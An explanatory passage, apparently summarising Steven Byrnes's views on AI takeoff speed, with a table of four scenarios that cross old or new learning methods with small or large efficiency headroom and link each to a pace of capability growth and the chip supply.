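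The Transformer is weak evidence about the next method, and Byrnes himself is cautious about the comparison. The Transformer is only one case, and people study it because it succeeded. It also became powerful through huge amounts of human text and compute, which he expects a brain-like method not to need.

There are four cases, because the learning method may be new or old, and there may be a lot or a little room left to make training more efficient. In each case, takeoff speed also depends on how many spare chips developers have.

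| Method | Headroom at human level | Takeoff it suggests | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Small | Gradual, at the pace of chip production, perhaps after a brief jump | Human-level AI already needs most of the available chips, and small efficiency gains don't make it much more capable |
| Old | Large | Fast, over months or a few years | AI researchers can find savings quickly even though the savings get harder to find and experiments need compute |
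| New | Small | Sudden, perhaps within weeks | The method needs far fewer chips than developers have, and extra compute makes it much more capable |
| New | Large | A weak, expensive first version, then rapid improvement over months or years | The first version is useful enough for developers to run it on large clusters, and the remaining savings take time to find |
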